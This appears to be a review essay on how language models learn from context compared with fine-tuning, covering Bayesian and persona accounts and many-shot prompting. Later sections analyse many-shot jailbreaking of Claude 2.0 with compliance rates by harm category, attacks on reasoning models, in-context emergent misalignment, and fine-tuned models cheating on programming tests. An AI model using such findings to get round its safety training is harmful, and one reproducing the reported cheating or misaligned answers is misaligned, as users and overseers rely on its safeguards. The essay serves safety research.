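Developers fine-tune models to stop them from giving harmful answers. In Bayesian terms, this could lower the prior of a harmful behaviour, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how to produce it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that separates the two. With the behaviour in question on one side and everything else on the other, its log odds are

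ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·ln(P⁺/P⁻)

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors, n is the number of examples and K is how efficiently the model uses them. P⁺ is the probability of an example under the behaviour it illustrates, and P⁻ its probability under the alternatives. As examples accumulate, the model's probability of producing the next one levels off at P⁺. Lowering ρ⁺ only delays the behaviour, whereas lowering P⁺ reduces the level it can ever reach.

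Cutting the prior odds may delay an attacker only briefly. In the review example, each demonstration multiplied the odds by ten, so if the prior odds were cut by a factor of 100, an attacker would need only two more examples. With the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula and the values from the table, the same cut would move the crossing point from 16 examples to 74, which would still fit in a long context window.

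Arora and colleagues first experimented with small transformers trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues had designed. When they fine-tuned these models on one of the five concepts, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that concept, though larger models needed more training first. With enough training, the probabilities within the other concepts fell too. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two outputs. This changed the probabilities within all the concepts, including the favoured one. Both kinds of training can therefore change more than the prior, at least in small models.

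Arora and colleagues next compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On harmful requests and three persona tests, the tuned version had a lower prior for the unwanted behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior without removing the knowledge. They suggest this may be because instruction tuning uses much less computation than pretraining. If so, the finding reflects how Meta trained one 2024 model, and safety training that uses more computation might have a larger effect.

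*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this picture to AI assistants in general. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, later training shifts it towards a particular assistant, and the conversation shifts it further. On this account, a prompt full of harmful requests that the assistant has apparently granted works because it is overwhelming evidence of an assistant that grants every request. The account also allows later training to teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling tools. The paper leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

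If examples are evidence about a character, their effect should depend on who is speaking. A cruel answer in the assistant's own turn is evidence that the assistant is cruel, but the same answer quoted on a web page is mainly evidence about the page, so γ should be close to zero for the quoted answer. Bigelow and colleagues put all their examples in the assistant's turns, so they didn't test this prediction.

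### Limits of the evidence

Other curves fit about as well as the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The average normalised error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of a curve from the small artificial models and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. They say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

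There is also direct evidence against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner must satisfy the martingale property, meaning its current prediction equals the average of its possible future predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 60 per cent for the next label in a series whose order carries no information. Its predictions for the following label, averaged over each possible next label in proportion to that label's probability, must also give "negative" 60 per cent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property and found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. They regard the hypothesis as falsified.

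Bigelow and colleagues' good fit does not contradict this, because they fitted their formula to averages over many prompts. The formula includes only the number of examples, so it can't represent the effect of order. In Xie and colleagues' small models, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. An average probability of 50 per cent might mean that every prompt gives about 50 per cent, or that half give almost 0 and the other half almost 100. The crossing point therefore describes a population of prompts, and a single conversation may cross at a very different point.

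The formula also allows for only two possibilities, the persona and its absence. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, went slightly further and read the relative weights of three personas from Llama's activations. Over 128 statements in character, the correct persona's weight rose from 0.33 to 0.95.

Most of the models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments were small, but they repeated the persona tests on Llama-3.1-70B, where the correlation was again 0.98 and the model began to adopt the personas after only a few examples. Steering was less reliable, following the formula only up to a certain strength, which varied with the persona. Beyond that strength, answers fell to chance even after many examples. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that these models may represent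 the persona in a way that adding a vector doesn't affect, or may not represent it distinctly.

Selecting a known concept is probably only part of in-context learning. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks and found that, with enough variety in the training tasks, one network could both recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones. A prior over known concepts covers only the first ability. The two abilities depended on different directions in the activations. Suppressing the directions for recognising familiar tasks ruined performance on those tasks but left performance on new ones mostly intact. Suppressing the directions for learning new tasks removed 85 to nearly 100 per cent of what the network gained from context on those tasks.

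In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it long lists of words produced by random walks on a hidden grid or ring, where only neighbouring words can follow each other. A model could predict the next word by copying what followed the current word earlier, or by inferring the layout. When they transplanted activations from one context into another, the model favoured valid neighbours even when the two words had never occurred together in the second context, which copying can't explain. But the effect appeared in later layers for these pairs than for pairs that had occurred together, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference work side by side.

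### How both accounts can be true

Bayes' rule determines which prediction the evidence supports, and gradient descent is one way to calculate it. The two can even coincide exactly. Take the model y = wx again, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Suppose that w has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero and that the y values contain Gaussian noise. The Bayesian estimate of w is then

Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ) = 10 / (5 + λ)

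where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. This is also ridge regression, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If λ is 5, the estimate is 1, which is the weight that a single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 produced from a starting weight of zero. With more than one weight, a single step is usually only an approximation.

Akyürek and colleagues found the same connection in trained regression networks, whose predictions approached those of Bayesian estimators as the networks became wider and deeper. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore interprets the gradient-descent constructions as ways of computing the Bayesian prediction.

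The implicit weight update that Dherin and colleagues describe is compatible with the Bayesian account for a different reason. The update exists whatever the network computes, so it can't be evidence for or against Bigelow and colleagues' formula, whose predictions could turn out to be wrong.

The two accounts also describe steering at different levels of detail. In the theorem, the vector that context adds differs from token to token, whereas standard steering adds the same vector at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a prompt does inside a model, and that steering works better when its strength varies by token. So an example and a steering vector can shift the log odds of a persona by the same amount while changing the activations in different ways.

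## Experiments comparing learning from context with fine-tuning

Direct comparisons in real language models only partly support the middle claim. In-context learning and fine-tuning on the same material often lead to different answers, and which works better depends on what the model has to do with the material.

### Early challenges to the gradient-descent account

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that much of the support for the gradient-descent account came from networks trained specifically on series of examples, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. For each of four classification tasks, they gave one copy of LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, up to eight labelled examples as demonstrations in its context. They fine-tuned other copies on the same examples for 200 passes, changing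 either all the weights or only part of one layer.

The demonstrations usually gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 36 to 49 per cent, and it took 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, which was comparable to a few demonstrations. The two methods also disagreed about the ten most likely next tokens, but copies fine-tuned with different learning rates and for different lengths of time mostly disagreed with each other too, which weakens the evidence for a difference between the methods.

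A better argument is that the order of demonstrations changes a language model's output, but order can't affect plain gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples before each step. In-context learning therefore can't be plain gradient descent. Common variants of gradient descent, which update the weights after each small batch, do depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning was much more sensitive to it.

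Dai and colleagues had found a modest similarity between the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning on the output of attention. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on networks with random weights, which can't learn from context. These networks scored about the same as the trained model, averaging 0.088 over five tasks compared with 0.086.

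The original measure also inflated the scores, because it rescaled every vector to length one before subtracting the vector for the bare question. Suppose that vector, z, has length 1, and that demonstrations and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each of length √3 and at right angles to z. Both sums have length 2, so after rescaling the two changes are

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

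Their cosine similarity is 1/4, purely because both contain −z. Removing the rescaling lowered the average similarity from 0.187 to 0.102 in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

Deutch and colleagues also noticed that context can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from later ones. When they trained each layer separately, the similarity rose to 0.167, still low. Demonstrations therefore do not act like ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. This is consistent with Dherin and colleagues' theorem, because the implicit weight update it describes need not resemble training.

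### Learning a pattern from samples

Later researchers have focused more on what each method can learn than on the algorithm. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented small formal languages (sets of strings that follow a grammar) so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. They tested 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They scored each model on whether it gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single wrong edit. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is chance.

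Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the context, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods had the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better in most models, although in-context learning came close in a few, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Repeating the strings several times helped fine-tuning but made in-context learning worse.

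When Ghosh and colleagues changed some rules of the grammar, the advantage of fine-tuning disappeared. Both methods did well on the variant closest to the original and poorly on the others. The same strings tended to be difficult for both methods, though this overlap shrank as the models learned the language better. In-context learning depended more than fine-tuning on which tokens made up the strings. It did worst when those tokens were rare in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

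### Drawing conclusions from new facts

The results look different when a model has to use facts in a way its training text never did. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash several sets of invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in its context.

One set contained 3,600 short examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked for the name, with four names to choose from. The model was right almost every time with the examples in its context, but the fine-tuned model was almost never right, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It always chose names that had come at the end of a training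 sentence. Researchers call this failure to reverse a learned fact the reversal curse.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing descriptions of celebrities | 3,600 examples | Context nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Reversing comparisons between nonsense words | 100 comparisons, each in ten examples | Context better, but by less |
| Completing syllogisms | 69 examples | Context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
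| Reasoning about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects | 2,200 short documents | Context better on reversals and syllogisms, little better on categories with one known fact |
| Applying an invented mathematical procedure | Varying numbers of examples | Context better with few examples, fine-tuning improved with more |

The fourth test put in-context learning at a slight disadvantage. Lampinen and colleagues included only about an eighth of the documents in the context window, because the documents repeated many facts and the model performed worse with long contexts.

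The fine-tuned model did get some reversals right in the fourth test, perhaps because it could also reach the answer through other facts. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can connect eagles with birds by association. In Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on some questions, such as the syllogisms. In-context learning did considerably worse when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.

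### Why context is often more flexible

Fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." makes the description more probable after the name, but nothing in that training step makes the name more probable after the description. If the sentence is in the context, the model can process it together with the question. The description comes after the name, so its vectors can already carry information about the name. When a question repeats the description, the model can attend to those vectors and recover the name. This explanation follows from how attention works, but the experiment did not measure it.

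Lampinen and colleagues tried a remedy whose results are consistent with this explanation. They gave a model the training facts in context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as learning from context on the celebrity facts, and better in many of the other tests. Fine-tuning can evidently store a reversed fact, but the fact has to be derived first and added to the training data.

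Earlier training limits what a model can learn from context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small networks to infer a curve from sample points. One network was trained on five kinds of simple wave, such as multiples of sin x, and another on four of these kinds plus weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. After more than 30 sample points, the first network had an average squared error of 0.049 on weighted sums of waves, and the second had 0.0015. Training on one kind of sum had prepared the second network to learn others from context. A pretrained Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on the same kind of task, had the same limitation.

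### New mappings and familiar tasks

A model has to rely mostly on its context when a task uses invented facts. With the restaurant reviews, the model had already learned what "positive" means before it saw the examples, so good performance after correct examples doesn't show that it learned from them how reviews map to labels.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, testing six language models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences typically lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs, labels and format look like,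 and that the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels in pretraining.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that this conclusion went too far. When they used longer contexts and measured probabilities as well as final answers, random labels made predictions worse in almost every case where correct labels had improved them. They also tested a mapping that no model could have learned beforehand, by asking Llama 2 models which of two members of the research team had written a private message. Given examples, the models learned to identify the writer at well above chance.

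Unlike random labels, swapped labels give a model a rule to learn. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it usually gave the swapped label. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. Larger models also did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning helped models learn such arbitrary labels but made them less likely to follow swapped ones.

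More recent results for small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights up to eight swapped examples. On two sets of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from more than 90 per cent correct to about 48 per cent, so it followed the swap about half the time. The examples had disrupted the old mapping without establishing the new one. (The paper's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence of anything. It counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and there can be none.)

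Eight examples may also be too few for a model to learn swapped labels. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model of the same size did adopt them when given many more examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion weights learned swapped labels on some tasks, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns them.

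*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares both methods on a swapped task, in which a model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Demonstrations alone worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better. The best results came from fine-tuning a model on prompts that contained demonstrations and also giving it demonstrations in the test.

Examples can therefore both identify a familiar task and teach a new mapping. They are least effective at teaching a mapping that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, at least in small models. Larger models already followed swapped labels more readily in 2023, so these failures may not carry over to the largest models of 2026. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense, although it relies on prior knowledge.

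### When fine-tuned behaviour spreads

Developers often put the same system prompt before every fine-tuning example, and the trained behaviour sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes under others too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays without a system prompt, which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, training under a prompt that produces a persona close to the default changes the default persona too, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, whereas training under a prompt for a very different character mostly changes that character.

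The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answers and cheating on programming tests. Before training, they averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without each system prompt, and measured the distance between the averages. After training, they measured narrowness, which for most behaviours is the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Distance and narrowness had a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

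The Qwen model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" cheated in 69.0 per cent of cases under that prompt and 69.5 per cent under others. To test whether distance has a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to respond under a playful mentor prompt as it would by default. They then trained it to cheat under the same prompt, and narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage. For goblins, the first stage only reduced narrowness from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

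Developers can also limit the spread by penalising any change in the model's behaviour under the default prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded the model for passing programming tests, this penalty cut cheating from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. All these contexts were system prompts, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for documents or long conversations.

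Zhao and colleagues also tested prompts against fine-tuning. A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 76.1 per cent, while fine-tuning without a system prompt raised it to 100 per cent. Adding a safety prompt to the fine-tuned model lowered the rate to 26.2 per cent. Each method could override much of the other's effect, but neither prompt completely overrode the training.

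Bad examples in the context, all from one narrow domain, can also lead a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this in-context emergent misalignment.

| | Text in the context | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Until the text leaves the window, unless notes or replies carry it forward | Every later conversation |
| Reach | Flexible use of new facts, but weaker against familiar label meanings | Strong on material like the training data; may stay tied to the training prompt or spread |
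| Data needed | Often a few examples, up to what fits in the window | Often hundreds or thousands, and more data keeps helping |
| Order effects | Large, and examples nearer the question count more | None in plain gradient descent, smaller than in context for common variants |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore the old weights; a contrary prompt may work only partly |

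## How behaviour changes as examples are added, from few to hundreds

GPT-3's context window typically had room for no more than 100 demonstrations, but newer windows can hold thousands. Many-shot prompting puts dozens to thousands of demonstrations in one context. It can be an inexpensive substitute for fine-tuning, but attackers can also use it to elicit behaviour that developers trained the model to avoid, by including examples of that behaviour.

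### Tasks that improve with more examples

According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of many-shot prompting in 2024 and found that hundreds of demonstrations substantially improved performance. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) added 11 open-weight models with 3.8 to 123 billion parameters and compared results on 21 tasks. They lengthened each prompt in stages from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding examples to those already there. The longest prompts had room for 7,252 short requests labelled by topic, but only 220 news articles with summaries.

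Classification improved steadily as the prompts grew. One of the datasets has 150 categories, so a few dozen examples can't include one of each. Summarisation also improved, but more and more slowly. Translation and multiple-choice science questions gained little. Mathematics improved only when the model was strong and the examples included worked solutions.

Zou and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on examples that resembled the question. They measured the score after removing the least similar tenth of the examples and divided it by the score after removing the most similar tenth. A ratio of 1 means that the most similar examples matter no more than the least similar ones. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation but much higher for classification. Much of the gain in classification therefore seems to come from having a close match in the context, which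 resembles the vote among nearest examples that Dragutinović and colleagues found in small networks.

The benefit of adding examples also depends on how much each one contains. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that performance on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving between 4 and 128 examples, probably because their longer answers contain more to learn from. Arora and colleagues similarly found that their small artificial models learned faster from longer examples. But long examples fill the window sooner. A geometry problem with its full reasoning can be about 30 times as long as a labelled banking query, according to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), so a prompt holds at most a few hundred such problems.

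### Where the gains stop

Many models stop improving well before their windows are full. All the models that Zou and colleagues tested improved up to 16,000 tokens on tasks that depended on finding similar examples. Some declined after 32,000, and the Llama 3.1 models declined after 64,000. Two of the largest models, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-70B, declined the most. Tasks that required learning from all the examples were harder. Many models struggled with them at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and every model got worse between 32,000 and 128,000. Arora and colleagues saw so much deterioration near the end of the window that they discarded the last tenth of their measurements.

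*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on mathematics problems. Qwen models built for contexts of a million tokens improved at first and then declined, with a sharp drop after 900 examples.

Adding examples also helps little when a model already knows the task. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), increasing the number of examples given to Gemini 1.5 Pro from 8 to 400 lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 82.3 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and raised it from 94.5 to 95.1 per cent on another. On science questions, accuracy fell from 57.1 per cent with 8 examples to 56.7 per cent with 250. In related tests where extra examples lowered the score, the model made more mistakes in the format of its answers.

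Unfamiliar rules give a model more to learn. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on mathematics with altered rules, which they must infer from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. The smallest Qwen models learned nothing, while Llama 3 8B climbed to 32.7 per cent, then dropped sharply after 128 examples.

### A power law for unwanted behaviour

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied jailbreaks that consist of a long series of examples in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new request. Their models dated from 2023, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0, so the results are now history. The equation they fitted is still useful for understanding what a defence does:

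average of −ln P(unwanted answer, given n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A value of 2 nats means a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, and a lower value means that the unwanted answer is more likely. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is the level it approaches but never reaches. If K is zero, the curve is a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

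If C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value with 4 examples is 4/√4, or 2 nats. With 64 examples it is 4/√64, or 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 61 per cent.

Suppose safety training doubles C to 8. Reaching 2 nats then takes 16 examples instead of 4, and reaching 0.5 nats takes 256 instead of 64. The attacker always needs four times as many examples, because 2^(1/α) = 4. Training has delayed the change in behaviour but not prevented it. Halving α instead would make the model learn more slowly from the examples.

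| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 8 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

Doubling C protects better than lowering α against 4 examples, and the two changes are equal at 16. Beyond 16 examples, lowering α protects better, and the gap widens as more are added. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect. Raising K would also help, since K = 3 would keep the probability below 5 per cent however many examples an attacker supplied.

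With no examples, the equation gives infinity. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues replace n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is another fitted constant, and this version also fits short prompts well. Both versions describe the probability of a particular answer, so neither gives a success rate directly. The exact wording of a long answer is always very improbable, even if the model is certain to comply in some form.

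### What the measurements found

The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which Claude 2.0 complied, in the four categories that Anil and colleagues tested.

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods and activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

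Anil and colleagues summarise their results as no effect with 5 examples and a consistent effect with 256. The claim about 5 examples fits these requests but not insults, which Claude 2.0 produced about half the time after 8 examples and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, all five models in the comparison, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave the malevolent answer almost every time after about 128 examples. Part of the team repeated the work with separate code on a public benchmark and reached similar conclusions.

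A test with only four examples would have suggested that Claude 2.0 was safe from this attack on harmful requests. Log probabilities can reveal a change while the success rate is still close to zero, which is why Anil and colleagues used them for their curves. (A steady build-up followed by a sudden change is also what Bigelow and colleagues' crossing points describe.)

Within the Claude 2.0 family, α rose with model size, so larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. Anil and colleagues feared that future models would be even more vulnerable unless developers found a remedy that didn't damage other abilities.

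The range of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples from the discrimination category alone did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests for deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Off-topic examples were less effective in most other categories, but their effect grew with their number. A natural explanation, on the Bayesian account, is that examples from a single category are consistent with an assistant lax about one subject, whereas a varied set is better evidence of an assistant lax about everything.

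### What ordinary safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through the usual stages of safety training: supervised learning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a scoring system rates highly. Both raised C, so unwanted answers became rarer when the context held few examples. Neither lowered α, and K hardly changed. Even training on short versions of the attack left α largely unchanged. This matches what Arora and colleagues found for the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B.

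Raising C may be enough if the context window is short. The longest prompts in the tests on harmful requests contained nearly 70,000 tokens. If they held 205 examples, each example averaged about 340 tokens. GPT-3's window would have held six examples of that length, and a window of one million tokens holds nearly 3,000. That is about 14 times as many as 205, enough at α = 0.5 to cancel out a nearly fourfold increase in C.

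This calculation assumes that the power law continues to 3,000 examples, but Anil and colleagues tested it only up to a few hundred. On harmless tasks, several models got worse at around that number or beyond. The equation can't represent this worsening, because its curve can flatten but never turn back up. Using it to predict the effect of thousands of examples, whether harmful or useful, is therefore risky.

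### What a shared curve says about the mechanism

Performance on six harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws in the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, it may be hard to prevent this kind of jailbreaking without weakening in-context learning.

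But quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve, and Anil and colleagues describe two. In the first, one attention unit averages information evenly over the n examples. An average of a few random examples varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and the effect of this variation on the expected success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the second, the attention unit also attends to a marker at the start of the text, which gets a smaller share of attention as examples are added. If the marker counts as much as one example, its share is 1/(n + 1), or 20 per cent with 4 examples and 1.5 per cent with 64. For large n, both mechanisms make the gap between the success rate and its final level shrink as a power law with an exponent of 1. On their own, they don't explain why larger models had a larger exponent.

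The shape of a learning curve can also depend on the material being learned. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers how much of a set of situations remains unmastered after D examples. If there are 100 equally common situations, the remaining share falls exponentially, as e^(−D/100), to 37 per cent after 100 examples and less than 1 per cent after 500. If a few situations are common and many are rare, as with words in a language, the curve becomes a power law. Harmful and harmless tasks might have similar curves simply because both contain a few common patterns and many rare ones.

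If harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, they should produce the same curve, so the finding is weak evidence that they do. Arora and colleagues also found that other equations fitted such curves about as well. A better test would be to suppress the activations that a model uses to learn from harmless examples and see whether harmful examples stop working too. Yan and colleagues used this method to separate two kinds of in-context learning in small transformers.

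### Newer models

The equation has no variable for the computation that reasoning models spend working through a problem in text before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini by giving them mathematics problems along with many examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. They also told the models to ignore the part of the prompt that contained the examples. More examples still made the attack more successful. But for any given number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more computation on reasoning. OpenAI had not trained either model to resist this attack.

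Small amounts of reasoning sometimes made the attack more successful. This happened when the examples gave seven times the correct answer, presumably because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. The attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on the original requests and up to 25 per cent on a reworded set, and extra reasoning had no obvious benefit. Zaremba and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the task, since even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

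Resistance to jailbreaks in general now varies widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that the cost of reliably breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran.

A model that resists harmful requests can still give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to harmless questions after reading examples of bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave 11 recent models 16 examples of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then asked harmless questions about other subjects. The share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers was at most 2 per cent in the Kimi and Qwen models, about 6 per cent in the Grok models and between 10 and 21 per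 cent in the Gemini models. Without examples, the models gave almost no such answers.

Afonin and colleagues also got misaligned answers using examples that weren't harmful. These were common false beliefs, such as the idea that red capes anger bulls, and the number of examples ranged from 2 to 32. Both models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, gave misaligned answers more often as examples were added. Gemini 3 Pro gave some with only 2 examples, and with 16, 24 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Across both kinds of example, they made nine comparisons between larger and smaller models in the same family. The larger model was misaligned more often in five and less often in one. Reasoning did not lower the rate here in Gemini 3 Flash, which was 12.8 per cent without reasoning and 15.9 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

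These results are compatible with the finding that narrow examples failed on Claude 2.0, because Anil and colleagues were trying to overcome refusals that developers had deliberately trained, whereas Afonin and colleagues asked questions that a model has no reason to refuse. The number of examples alone does not determine whether misalignment emerges. Afonin and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 256 examples of insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that the effect in one Gemini model depended heavily on whether the prompt presented the bad answers as demonstrations to continue, but that this made no difference in several other frontier models.

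## Experiments that present the same text as an example, a document or a tool result

In-context emergent misalignment is named after an effect of fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that isn't merely a loss of ability. In the original case, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. If a model learns to give bad medical advice during fine-tuning and then gives more of it, that doesn't count, because the training taught it to do so.

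Narrow bad examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Prompts in earlier experiments listed questions with bad answers and left the last answer blank for the model to fill in. Such a prompt exposes the model to harmful text and also presents that text as behaviour to continue, rather than as information to consult, which Liu and colleagues call continuation framing. To separate the two, they kept the harmful text fixed and changed how the prompt presented it. Of the studies covered here, theirs most directly tests the strong claim that any text can install a new policy, whatever its source or label.

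### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

The harmful text consisted of reckless answers from two public datasets, one about finance and one about extreme sports. Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of eight answers from each dataset. One version of the prompt presented each answer as a demonstration, placed after the user's question. The other presented the same answers, word for word and in the same order, as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. With each set in each version, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions on subjects ranging from philosophy to quick ways of making money, giving 640 answers per version for each dataset.

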